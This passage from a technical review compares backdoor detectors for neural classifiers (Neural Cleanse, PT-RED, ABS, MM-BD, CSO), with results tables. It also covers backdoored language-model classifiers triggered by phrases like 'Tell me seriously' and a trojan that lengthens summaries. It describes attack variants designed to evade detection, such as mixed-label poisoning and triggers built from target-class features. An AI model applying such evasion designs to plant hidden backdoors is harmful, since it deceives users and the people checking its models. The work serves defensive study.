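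| | Clean classifier | Backdoored classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest trigger for any pair | 24 (cat to dog) | 21 (automobile to airplane, ship to airplane) |
| Average over all pairs | 58 | 55 |
| Lowest average for one target | 46 (dog) | 31 (airplane) |
| Next lowest average | 48 (deer) | 45 (bird) |

The smallest trigger has size 24 in the clean classifier and 21 in the backdoored one, so it hardly separates them, but the average size for each target class separates them well. Although the attack had only one source class, the triggers leading to airplane are small for every source, whereas dog is easy to reach from cat and deer but not from automobile or truck. Xiang and colleagues noticed the same spillover in their own backdoored networks and called it "collateral damage". They also explain it by similarity, saying that a trigger learned on one source class works on classes that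 resemble it.

An average over pairs only roughly approximates a joint search, which has to find one trigger for all the sources. These are also just two networks. Neural Cleanse's poor results on single-source attacks show that the spillover can be too weak to help.

It isn't clear that the cat-to-dog trigger would set off a pairwise detector. Fitting a Gamma distribution to the reciprocals of all 90 sizes in the clean classifier, by their mean and standard deviation, gives a $p$-value of about 0.12 for the largest reciprocal, that of cat to dog, which is too high to raise an alarm. The $p$-value is high because other pairs also need small triggers: ship to airplane needs one of size 29, deer to dog 31, frog to bird 32 and dog to cat 33. This test is a simplified form of PT-RED's, and it uses the sizes of patches rather than of additive changes.

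PT-RED has an optional correction for similar classes. If the classifier already mislabels some pictures of the source class as the target, the search has fewer labels left to flip and ends at a smaller change. The correction uses the course of the search to estimate how large a change would have produced those initial errors, and adds that amount to the result. Xiang and colleagues tried PT-RED with and without the correction on 25 clean CIFAR-10 classifiers and got no false alarms either way, so the experiment can't show whether it helps. The correction also doesn't cover every natural trigger, because a network could label every hummingbird correctly and still be easy to fool with a junco's beak.

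### The two detectors on clean classifiers

Wang and colleagues ran both detectors on the clean classifiers of their benchmark. The table gives the share that each detector passed as clean.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 56.7% | 53.3% | 30% | 66.7% |
| PT-RED | 76.7% | 90% | 100% | 66.7% |

These figures do not show that similar classes caused the false alarms. If anything, they run against the simple prediction, because Neural Cleanse, whose joint search should be less sensitive to a similar pair, did worst on TinyImageNet, where PT-RED raised no alarms. But Wang and colleagues had simplified PT-RED on the larger datasets to avoid searching every pair, so its perfect score there is little evidence of how a full pairwise search would handle similar classes such as plunger and drumstick.

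The number of classes could also explain Neural Cleanse's 30%. Its usual threshold of 2 applies to each class separately. If innocent scores followed a normal curve, each would fall more than two standard deviations below the middle about 2.3% of the time. The chance that at least one class does so is 21% with ten classes, 90% with 100 and 99% with 200. PT-RED's $p$-value accounts for the number of scores. Wang and colleagues chose the best-performing threshold for each rival, so these percentages don't apply directly. The 30% also comes from only ten TinyImageNet classifiers. Still, a threshold that ignores the number of classes will tend to fail when there are 200 of them, however distinct they are.

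The CIFAR-10 results give the clearest reason for caution about blaming false alarms on similar classes. PT-RED flagged none of the 25 clean classifiers that Xiang and colleagues trained, but 7 of the 30 that Wang and colleagues trained. If both sets were equally prone to false alarms, all seven would fall among the 30 only about 1% of the time. Both experiments used the same ten classes, so class similarity can't explain the difference. The networks differ (a ResNet-20 and a ResNet-18), and the thresholds may differ too.

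TrojAI provides better evidence that similar classes cause false alarms. Most pictures in its second round show synthetic traffic signs, each a coloured shape with a symbol in the middle, and some signs in the same classifier differ only in the symbol. In one clean model, two classes are blue octagons. ABS found a small trigger that makes the model classify one as the other, and the trigger resembles the other sign's symbol. Both ABS and Neural Cleanse reported this model as backdoored. Liu and colleagues estimate that up to 40% of the round's 552 clean models have natural triggers that are hard to tell from planted ones.

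IARPA responded by using adversarial training in the third round to push the classes further apart. ABS then raised fewer false alarms for triggers of the same maximum size. We would expect this if closeness between classes caused the false alarms, though adversarial training also changes other things about a network.

Natural triggers also have causes other than class similarity. A detector that allows large triggers will find more natural ones in any classifier, because a big enough piece of a truck makes most pictures look like a truck. With a limit of 3,200 pixels, ABS flagged over 400 of the 552 clean models. *EX-RAY* also notes that a dataset in which some feature of a class is overrepresented can produce a natural trigger between classes that look nothing alike. *Advancing Security in AI Systems* (2024) attributes the many false alarms of TABOR, the extension of Neural Cleanse, to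 small natural features, but doesn't report how many came from each of the causes above.

### Checking what a trigger is made of

If natural and planted triggers can be equally small, size can't reliably distinguish them. Liu and colleagues propose symmetric feature differencing, which examines a trigger's content instead. A trigger that makes a classifier label cats as dogs is natural if it adds the features that ordinarily distinguish dogs from cats, but probably planted if it adds a purple polygon.

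The method needs a few clean pictures of each class, about ten in the main experiments, and another detector to supply the triggers. It works on the network's internal features, because reconstructed triggers usually look like noise even when they activate the features of a real object. Let $a(x)$ be the list of features at a late layer and $h$ the part of the network that turns them into a label. For a picture $x_s$ from the source class and a picture $x_t$ from the target class, the method looks for a mask $M$ such that

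$$h\big(M \odot a(x_t) + (1-M) \odot a(x_s)\big) = t$$

$$h\big(M \odot a(x_s) + (1-M) \odot a(x_t)\big) = s$$

In words, swapping the features that $M$ selects between the two pictures also swaps their labels. The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each feature, and an intermediate value mixes the two pictures. The search starts with every value at 1, which swaps all the features and therefore the labels. It then shrinks the mask as far as it can. To find one mask for two whole classes, the method pairs their pictures at random.

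It computes two such masks. $M_1$ separates the source class from the target class, and $M_2$ separates clean source pictures from the same pictures with the trigger. The trigger counts as natural if the masks overlap enough:

$$\sum_i \min(M_{1,i}, M_{2,i}) > 0.8 \times \min\Big(\sum_i M_{1,i}, \sum_i M_{2,i}\Big)$$

Suppose that five features give $M_1 = (1, 0, 1, 0, 0.5)$. A trigger with $M_2 = (1, 0, 0.9, 0, 0)$ has an overlap of 1.9, above the required 1.52, so it counts as natural. A trigger with $M_2 = (0, 1, 0.2, 0, 0)$ has an overlap of 0.2, below the required 0.96, so it fails. Because the search is imprecise, a trigger that fails this test still counts as natural if each mask, used in place of the other, swaps the labels on more than 80% of the pictures. The classifier passes as clean if all its triggers are natural.

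The exchange has to work in both directions because a trigger can make a classifier label a cat as a dog by hiding catlike features, without adding doglike ones. Dropping one of the two conditions lowered accuracy by about one to six percentage points on TrojAI models with polygon triggers, so the symmetry in the method's name contributes modestly to its success.

Maximising a margin sets aside the features that two classes share and keeps those that separate them. Symmetric feature differencing also finds the separating features, but it treats a trigger built from them as benign.

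### How many false alarms it removes

Liu and colleagues applied the method to triggers that ABS had found.

| Models | Clean models flagged by ABS | With feature differencing | Backdoors found by ABS | With feature differencing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI round 2, polygon triggers | 218 of 552 | 19 | 254 of 276 | 198 |
| TrojAI round 3, polygon triggers | 208 of 504 | 46 | 235 of 252 | 200 |
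| TrojAI round 4, polygon triggers | 355 of 504 | 53 | 137 of 143 | 105 |
| ImageNet, patch triggers | 7 of 17 | 0 | 7 of 7 | 7 |

Combined with Neural Cleanse on the second round, it cut false alarms from 332 to 73 and detections from 180 to 127. It is hard to call a loss of 53 out of 180 detections small, as Liu and colleagues do, but someone who scans mostly clean models might accept it.

The comparison also slightly overstates the method's benefit, because Liu and colleagues gave ABS a generous size limit so that it would miss few backdoors, which left many false alarms to remove. Two other results avoid this problem. On hidden test models that IARPA scored itself, adding feature differencing raised the AUC from 0.74 to 0.89 in the second round and from 0.55 to 0.90 in the fourth. Liu and colleagues also tested composite attacks, in which the trigger is the presence of ordinary features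 from two classes together, such as a butterfly in a picture of a cat, and this time they let ABS use its best size limit. Across five datasets with 100 backdoored and 100 clean models, ABS alone found 71 backdoors and raised 45 false alarms, while ABS with feature differencing found 92 and raised 21.

None of these counts is specific to similar classes. The method dismisses any trigger made of the target class's own features. In one clean CIFAR-10 classifier, it correctly dismissed a trigger that resembles a deer's antlers, which would be a natural trigger for deer even if no other class looked like deer.

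The method can fail when the classes are most similar. *EX-RAY* describes a clean model with two signs so similar that even their central symbols look alike. Almost any slight disturbance may turn one into the other, so the trigger that ABS found need not contain the features that separate them. The masks then have little in common, and the method does not remove the false alarm. It can also miss a real backdoor when the trigger resembles the target. In a backdoored model where the source and target signs differ mainly in having a red or a white border, the attacker's trigger happened to be a red polygon, and the method dismissed it as natural.

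An attacker could arrange this on purpose. Liu and colleagues used pieces of a dog picture as triggers for the dog class. Their detector caught all ten backdoors when the piece was size 80 or 120, eight of ten at size 160 and five of ten at size 200. The largest piece also made clean classifiers label 70% of pictures as dogs, so the attacker gained rather little by poisoning the training set.

Unlearning, which *Neural Cleanse* introduced to remove backdoors, is another way to tell planted triggers from natural ones. It trains the network further on pictures that carry the reconstructed trigger but keep their correct labels. Liu and colleagues tried it on five clean and five backdoored CIFAR-10 classifiers. The average size of the smallest trigger rose from 19 to 97 in the backdoored classifiers but only from 26 to 60 in the clean ones, which also lost more accuracy (2.8 percentage points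 against 1.0). In the clean classifier described earlier, the cat-to-dog trigger grew from 24 to 59 and was still among the smallest of the 90. A network can lose a planted association without harm to the rest of its task, but it needs the features that a natural trigger exploits to tell cats from dogs.

Feature differencing evaluates a trigger only after another detector has found it. Yang and colleagues instead change the search for the trigger by adding CSO, a penalty on a class's own features, to Neural Cleanse and PT-RED.

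## Removing a class's own features before scoring it

Directly maximising the margin raises the scores of classes with close neighbours, but it does little to lower the high score of an isolated class. In the linear example with 200 classes, an isolated class still scored 2.3 times as high as a paired one under score C. Class subspace orthogonalization (CSO), which Yang and colleagues presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, works on the isolated class instead.

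An innocent class's score comes entirely from its intrinsic features, which the classifier uses to recognise genuine members, while a backdoor's target class also gets part of its score from the trigger. The method therefore excludes each class's intrinsic features from the search for that class. Innocent classes should then lose most of their scores, while the target keeps the part that comes from the trigger. This should lower the false peaks in clean classifiers and make a faint backdoor easier to see.

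### The linear argument

Yang and colleagues work out the idea for a linear classifier and score A, the maximum logit. The logit of class $k$ is $w_k \cdot x$, and the search covers inputs of length 1. They assume that the weights of an innocent class are a sum of that class's own training examples, none of them with a negative coefficient:

$$w_k = \sum_i \gamma_i\, x_i^{(k)}, \qquad \gamma_i \geq 0$$

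The weights of the target class $t$ have one more term, a multiple of a poisoned example $b$:

$$w_t = \sum_i \gamma_i\, x_i^{(t)} + \alpha b$$

Without further limits, the maximum logit of a class is the length of its weight vector, which can be longest for an innocent class. If the input must also be orthogonal to every genuine example of the class under inspection ($x_i^{(k)} \cdot x = 0$ for all $i$), every term in an innocent class's logit is zero, and so is the logit. For the target class, only the poisoned example's term remains. The logit is then largest when the input points along $b_\perp$, the part of $\alpha b$ orthogonal to all the genuine target examples. Its maximum is $|b_\perp|$, which is positive as long as the poisoned example is not a linear combination of the genuine ones.

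An invented classifier with three features (fur, wheels and the trigger) shows the effect. Genuine cats have feature values $(1,0,0)$ and genuine trucks have $(0,1,0)$. The attacker adds the trigger to a truck, giving $(0,1,3)$, and labels it a cat.

| Class | Weights | Maximum logit | Maximum logit at right angles to the class's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat (target) | (2, 1, 3) | 3.7 | 3.2 |
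| Truck (innocent) | (0, 5, 0) | 5.0 | 0 |

The truck class has the higher logit at first, and a detector built on score A would flag it. With the constraint, only the cat class has a positive score.

Both the trigger and the poisoned truck's wheels contribute to the cat class's remaining score. A labelling mistake, such as a truck without a trigger labelled as a cat, would therefore also leave a positive score in a clean classifier.

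The assumption about innocent classes is doubtful too. Yang and colleagues say that it holds for the multi-class forms of linear support vector machines and the perceptron, two classic ways of training a linear classifier. But when the usual multi-class perceptron makes a mistake, it adds the example to the weights of the correct class and subtracts it from the weights of the class that wrongly won. If training had subtracted one cat example from the truck weights, they would be $(-1,5,0)$, and the constrained truck score would be 1 instead of 0. Innocent scores would still fall a long way, but the scores would no longer split cleanly into zero and positive.

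### The same constraint on a margin

The derivation applies only to the logit. Even when the constraint holds a class's own logit at zero, the search can raise the margin by pushing the other classes' logits below zero, so a class that is not a backdoor target still keeps some margin.

How much it keeps depends on the number of rivals. The following calculation, which is not in the paper, uses the 200 linear classes from the earlier example. Of these, 198 form pairs with a cosine of 0.9 and two are isolated. Each class's weight vector is taken as the one direction of its intrinsic features. One paired class now has a backdoor, which adds a trigger component of length $0.3w$ to its weights, at right angles to everything else.

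| Class | Maximum margin | Maximum margin with the class's own direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| Paired, innocent | 0.44w | 0.10w |
| Isolated, innocent | 1.00w | 0.10w |
| Paired, backdoor target | 0.53w | 0.31w |

Under score C, the isolated classes score highest, and the backdoor's target class is missed because it scores well below them. When the search cannot use each class's own direction, the isolated classes no longer score highest. No single input can push the outputs for 199 rival classes far below zero at once, so all the classes without a backdoor score near $0.10w$, and the target class scores three times as much.

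The two changes to the search complement each other because switching from B to C mainly raises the scores of classes with close neighbours, while removing a class's own direction mainly lowers the scores of isolated classes.

### A penalty in place of a constraint

The strict constraint fails on real data. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values, and each class has 5,000 training pictures. Unless those pictures lie in a smaller subspace, they span the whole space, so no input of length 1 is orthogonal to all of them. The poisoned example would then also be a combination of genuine ones, and removing their directions would leave nothing of it. With only ten pictures per class, a defender would usually remove too little. Many inputs would satisfy the constraint, but the pictures span at most ten directions, and the class's weights usually extend beyond them.

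CSO therefore uses a penalty that discourages resemblance to the class without forbidding it. It also compares the network's internal features instead of pixels. Let $\phi(x)$ be the list of features that the network computes for input $x$ at its last convolutional layer, and let $h$ be the rest of the network, which turns features into a label.

The first step finds out which features matter for each class. The defender learns a mask $v_k$ with a value between 0 and 1 for every feature by minimising

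$$\sum_{x \in D_k} \Big[ L\big(h(v_k \odot \phi(x)),\, k\big) - L\big(h((1-v_k) \odot \phi(x)),\, k\big) \Big]$$

where $D_k$ is the small set of clean pictures of class $k$ and $L$ is the classification loss. The first term is small if the network still recognises the class from the features that the mask keeps. The second term rewards the mask if the network fails to recognise the class from everything else. For deer, the mask should keep whatever the network relies on, whether that is antlers or woodland.

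Each class needs its own mask. When Yang and colleagues used one mask for all classes, detection fell from 96% to 88% for a single-source patch attack and from 70% to 36% for a harder variant.

The second step measures how closely a candidate input resembles the class:

$$P_t(x) = \frac{1}{|D_t|} \sum_{x' \in D_t} \max\big(0,\ \cos(\phi(x),\, v_t \odot \phi(x'))\big)$$

The cosine is 1 when two lists of features point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The penalty counts negative cosines as 0, so the search cannot lower the penalty further by pointing away from the class. Without this rule, the 96% falls to 70%.

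The search for class $t$ then maximises

$$g_t(x) - \max_{k \neq t} g_k(x) - \lambda P_t(x)$$

with $\lambda$ set to 400. The class's score is the margin at the input where the search ends, without the penalty. An invented case with two candidate inputs per class shows how the penalty changes the outcome.

| Class | Input | Margin | Resemblance $P$ | Margin − 400$P$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck (innocent) | Strong truck features | 60 | 0.50 | −140 |
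| Truck (innocent) | Faint mixture | 12 | 0.02 | 4 |
| Deer (target) | Strong deer features | 55 | 0.50 | −145 |
| Deer (target) | Trigger | 50 | 0.10 | 10 |

MM-BD would record a margin of 60 for truck and 55 for deer, so it would either flag neither class or wrongly flag truck. With the penalty, the search for truck ends at the faint mixture and records a margin of 12, while the search for deer ends at the trigger and records 50.

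The defender needs labelled clean pictures for this method. Yang and colleagues used ten per class and got similar results with five. With one per class, only 70% of runs on clean CIFAR-10 networks passed, compared with 86% for MM-BD, which uses no pictures. With 30% of the pictures mislabelled, detection of the patch attack fell only from 96% to 90%. The penalty also has to be heavy enough. With $\lambda$ at 100 instead of 400, 84% of clean runs passed and detection of the patch attack was 70%.

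### Backdoors planted with very little poison

To make detection hard, Yang and colleagues looked for the lowest poisoning rate at which each attack's trigger still worked about 90% of the time. For a pasted patch on CIFAR-10, that rate was 0.1%, or 50 images, a tenth of the number Wang and colleagues had used.

They also devised a stealthier attack, called mixed-label, that affects classes other than the source class less often. Their ordinary patch was meant for one source class, but it also made the network classify 54% of triggered pictures from the other classes as the target. In the mixed-label attack, the attacker also adds the trigger to some pictures from those other classes but keeps their correct labels, so the network learns to ignore the trigger there. That share fell from 54% to 25% for the patch and from 36% to 4% for a single bright pixel.

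For each dataset, they trained ten clean networks and ten backdoored networks per attack, using only 40 classes of TinyImageNet. They ran every detector five times on each network, with different random starting points. The detection rates below are calculated from the published figures and averaged over all the attacks on each dataset (19 for CIFAR-10, 16 for the German traffic signs and 15 for TinyImageNet).

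| Detector | Dataset | Clean runs passed | With CSO | Backdoors detected | With CSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-BD | CIFAR-10 | 86% | 96% | 46% | 76% |
| MM-BD | GTSRB | 76% | 86% | 55% | 81% |
| MM-BD | TinyImageNet | 78% | 88% | 56% | 78% |
| Neural Cleanse | CIFAR-10 | 72% | 70% | 48% | 63% |
| Neural Cleanse | GTSRB | 62% | 74% | 57% | 69% |
| Neural Cleanse | TinyImageNet | 10% | 28% | 61% | 69% |
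| PT-RED | CIFAR-10 | 62% | 72% | 51% | 60% |
| PT-RED | GTSRB | 42% | 66% | 46% | 59% |
| PT-RED | TinyImageNet | 100% | 100% | 50% | 65% |

The gain in detection is large for all three detectors on all three datasets, but the gain on clean networks is less certain. For MM-BD, each ten-point rise is five runs out of 50, which a single network could produce by going from failing all its runs to passing them all. Across the three datasets, 120 of 150 runs passed without CSO and 135 passed with it, but these runs come from only 30 networks.

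MM-BD does worse here than in the original benchmark, where it raised no false alarms on the ten clean TinyImageNet classifiers. Here 11 of 50 runs raised one, so at least three of the ten networks failed at least once. If the scores followed the exponential curve of the earlier calculation, the imprecise fit of the null distribution with about 40 classes would produce a false alarm rate of only around 8%. Something about the classes or the training probably adds to that rate, and isolated classes are a plausible cause, but Yang and colleagues don't report which classes set off the alarms. Listing them, with the distance from each to its nearest neighbour, would test the explanation on which the method rests.

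CSO should also help Neural Cleanse and PT-RED with natural triggers. It penalizes a small change that turns cats into dogs by adding doglike features, so the search has to find a different change, which will usually be larger. It would not stop a change that works by hiding catlike features, because the penalty applies only to the features of the putative target. On the traffic signs, where many classes differ in a single symbol, the share of clean runs that PT-RED passed rose by 24 points, its largest gain. That fits the prediction, but a third of the clean runs still failed. Neural Cleanse with CSO still flagged 72% of clean runs on TinyImageNet.

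Some attacks were hard to detect even with MM-BD and CSO combined. On CIFAR-10 with one source class, the combination detected 20% of backdoors using the warping trigger WaNet, 48% of those whose trigger varies from picture to picture, and 36% of those using Bpp, which reduces the number of colours in a picture. On a vision transformer, it detected 78% of ordinary patch attacks but only 20% of mixed-label ones. An attack that trains the network to hide the difference between clean and triggered pictures cut the detection rate to 40%, although MM-BD alone detected none of those backdoors. The mixed-label attack gets harder to detect as the attacker adds more correctly labelled pictures. When there were three times as many correctly labelled pictures as mislabelled ones, the detection rate for the patch fell to 46%.

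Low poisoning rates explain part of this. When Yang and colleagues raised the poisoning rate to 10% for four of the less conventional attacks, using all other classes as sources, MM-BD's detection rates ranged from 66% to 98% without CSO and from 88% to 100% with it. For WaNet, detection was slightly better without CSO (98% against 96%). CSO is therefore most useful when the backdoor is weak.

### The margin against the logit

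In the same experiments, Yang and colleagues ran a second version of the detector on CIFAR-10 that maximises only the class's logit (score A) under the same penalty. This is the only direct comparison of a margin with a logit on the same networks. The table gives detection rates for attacks with one source class.

| Attack | Margin alone (MM-BD) | Margin with CSO | Logit with CSO |
|---|---|---|---|
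| Patch | 66% | 96% | 88% |
| Patch, mixed-label | 40% | 70% | 46% |
| Chessboard | 32% | 78% | 78% |
| Chessboard, mixed-label | 0% | 66% | 46% |
| One pixel | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| One pixel, mixed-label | 20% | 94% | 46% |
| Blended patch | 52% | 84% | 78% |
| Blended patch, mixed-label | 12% | 78% | 72% |
| WaNet | 0% | 20% | 18% |
| Trigger that varies by picture | 10% | 48% | 48% |
| Bpp | 0% | 36% | 30% |

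The margin with CSO did better than the logit with CSO in 13 of 19 cases, including the eight attacks that use all nine other classes as sources, and tied in the other six. On average, the margin detected 76% and the logit 67%. Ten networks per attack is a small sample, but it is unlikely that all 13 differences favored the margin by chance.

The margin outperforms the logit most against the mixed-label attacks, averaging 77% to the logit's 53%. Suppression may be one reason, since it affects only the margin, and it may matter most when the target's own logit rises little. Yang and colleagues did not measure suppression and boosting separately.

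This comparison supports the claim that margins make a detector more sensitive, but not the claim that they prevent false alarms, because both versions passed 96% of clean runs. It covers only the ten classes of CIFAR-10, so it provides little evidence about similar classes. It also leaves out score B, the one Wang and colleagues expected to fail.

The table also shows that adding the penalty improves detection more than choosing the margin over the logit. Adding the penalty to the margin raises average detection over the 19 attacks by 30 percentage points, from 46% to 76%. With the penalty in place, using the margin instead of the logit adds nine points. A logit search with the penalty beats MM-BD without it on all 11 single-source attacks, and it passes more clean runs (96% against 86%). The table doesn't show how much the margin helps without the penalty, because Yang and colleagues did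 not run the plain maximum-logit detector. Many of that detector's failures might come from strong intrinsic features, which the penalty removes for both scores. If so, the choice between margin and logit would have mattered more before CSO than after it.

### How much classes overlap inside the network

CSO assumes that a trigger's features differ from the target class's own. Yang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by comparing target-class images with three groups: source images without the trigger, source images with it, and other target-class images. For each group, they averaged the masked cosine at the last convolutional layer.

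| Attack | Source pictures | Source pictures with trigger | Other target pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| Chessboard | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| One pixel | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.71 |
| Blended patch | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| WaNet | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Trigger that varies by picture | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Clean-label | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.77 |
| Bpp | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.73 |

For six of the eight attacks, adding the trigger makes a source picture resemble the target class slightly less, even though the network now assigns it to that class. A search that avoids the target's features can therefore still find the trigger, as the method requires. For Bpp and the varying trigger, adding the trigger more than doubles the resemblance. The penalty should make these triggers harder to detect, and Bpp has the lowest detection rate of the eight when all other classes are sources (36%).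 But MM-BD with CSO found 84% of the varying triggers, so overlap only partly explains the detection rates.

In the first column, pictures of other classes overlap with the target's features by 0.24 to 0.39, compared with 0.50 to 0.77 for pictures of the target class itself. Yang and colleagues call the overlap significant and say it comes from shared attributes, since dogs, cats, horses and frogs all have eyes and legs. A penalty on dog features therefore also covers some cat features. That should do little harm to a margin search, which already gains nothing from features that raise the logits of both classes. It could matter more for PT-RED, which adds its changes to real pictures. A cat picture already resembles the dog class, so it is penalized before the search changes anything.

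These figures are averages over all the source classes, so an average of 0.3 could include a pair such as cat and dog at 0.6 and others near 0.2. Yang and colleagues give no values for single pairs and none for TinyImageNet, where near-duplicates such as the plunger and the drumstick would be a harder test. If two classes shared nearly all their features, masking one class's features would also mask nearly all of the other's.

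How alike the classes look does not reveal these overlaps either. In *Model Orthogonalization*, Tao, Liu and colleagues measure the distance between two classes by how hard it is to make a network classify images of one as the other. They report that turtle and bird are closer than cat and dog in many publicly available networks.

An attacker who knows about CSO could build the trigger from the target's own features. Yang and colleagues tried this with dog as the target, blending random crops of a dog's face into the poisoned pictures. At the strongest blend, the triggered pictures overlapped with the dog class by 0.64, almost as much as dog pictures overlapped with each other (0.67). The detector still caught the backdoor in 90% of runs. This fits poorly with the explanation of how CSO works, since the penalty should have hidden most of that trigger. Yang and colleagues don't report MM-BD's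 result without the penalty, which would show whether CSO was responsible for the detection.

### From pictures to text

The clearest evidence about false alarms comes from language models. *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looked for backdoors in models that label film reviews as positive or negative, or sort questions into seven topics. The trigger in many of the attacks was the phrase "Tell me seriously". The detector searches for words that, when added to clean prompts from the other classes, most increase the target label's probability relative to the correct label's. This margin is a difference of probabilities averaged over real prompts, whereas MM-BD's is a difference of logits at one invented input.

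Words that express the target sentiment outrank the trigger in this search. In a model with a backdoor to "positive", the top candidates included "Effective" and "infectious", while the trigger word "seriously" ranked 830th. Every class has such words, which are the textual counterpart of natural triggers. Penalizing words that push the model's internal features in the direction of genuine positive reviews moved "seriously" up to second place and "Effective" down to 2,354th.

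Across eight combinations of model and task, with ten clean models each, the search on the margin alone flagged 76 of the 80 clean models, while the search with the penalty flagged 5. Without the penalty, the search also rarely identified the right target in backdoored models.

A false alarm rate of 95% shows how badly a margin can perform when intrinsic features dominate it. For the two-label task, the detector compares the largest margin with a fixed cutoff of 0.9, and some three-word phrases reached 0.997 in a clean model. An ordinary class can therefore cause a false alarm without standing out from the others, unlike the isolated class in the TinyImageNet argument. The seven-topic task uses a $p$-value like MM-BD's, but the detector still flagged all 40 clean models. The test itself may be partly responsible, because it has only six scores to fit.

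The penalty needed redesigning before it worked on text. The image version, which compares features with those of the target class, did much worse than a version that compares the change a word causes with the change from a source prompt to a target prompt. Li and colleagues also found that both versions of their detector missed all ten backdoors that used "fabulous magnificent" to make the classifier label reviews positive. This trigger was easier to notice in other ways, because other words of praise also activated the backdoor in many cases and a simple filter for out-of-place words removed the trigger.

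Similar meanings can spread a backdoor as well as hide it. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who trains a model to write long summaries when the user asks it to summarise "briefly" instead of "tersely". Other words for "briefly" then lengthen the summaries too, so honest users set off the backdoor by accident. The paper's detector is another adaptation of CSO that uses the change in response length instead of the margin.

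A third extension returns to images and addresses an attack that uses no trigger. In *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and Its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2026) hide an unlisted class inside a listed one, for example by labelling every airplane as a ship in a classifier that has no airplane class. Their detector searches for an input that the network classifies confidently even though it resembles none of the known classes. Its AUC was 0.89 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.58 for MM-BD, and 0.77 on ten TinyImageNet classes, compared with 0.60 for MM-BD.

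In this setting the penalty covers the features of every known class at once, so a hidden class that closely resembles a known one has few features left for the search to find. The 90 combinations tested on CIFAR-10 include cats hidden among dogs and airplanes hidden among frogs, but the paper reports only the overall AUC.
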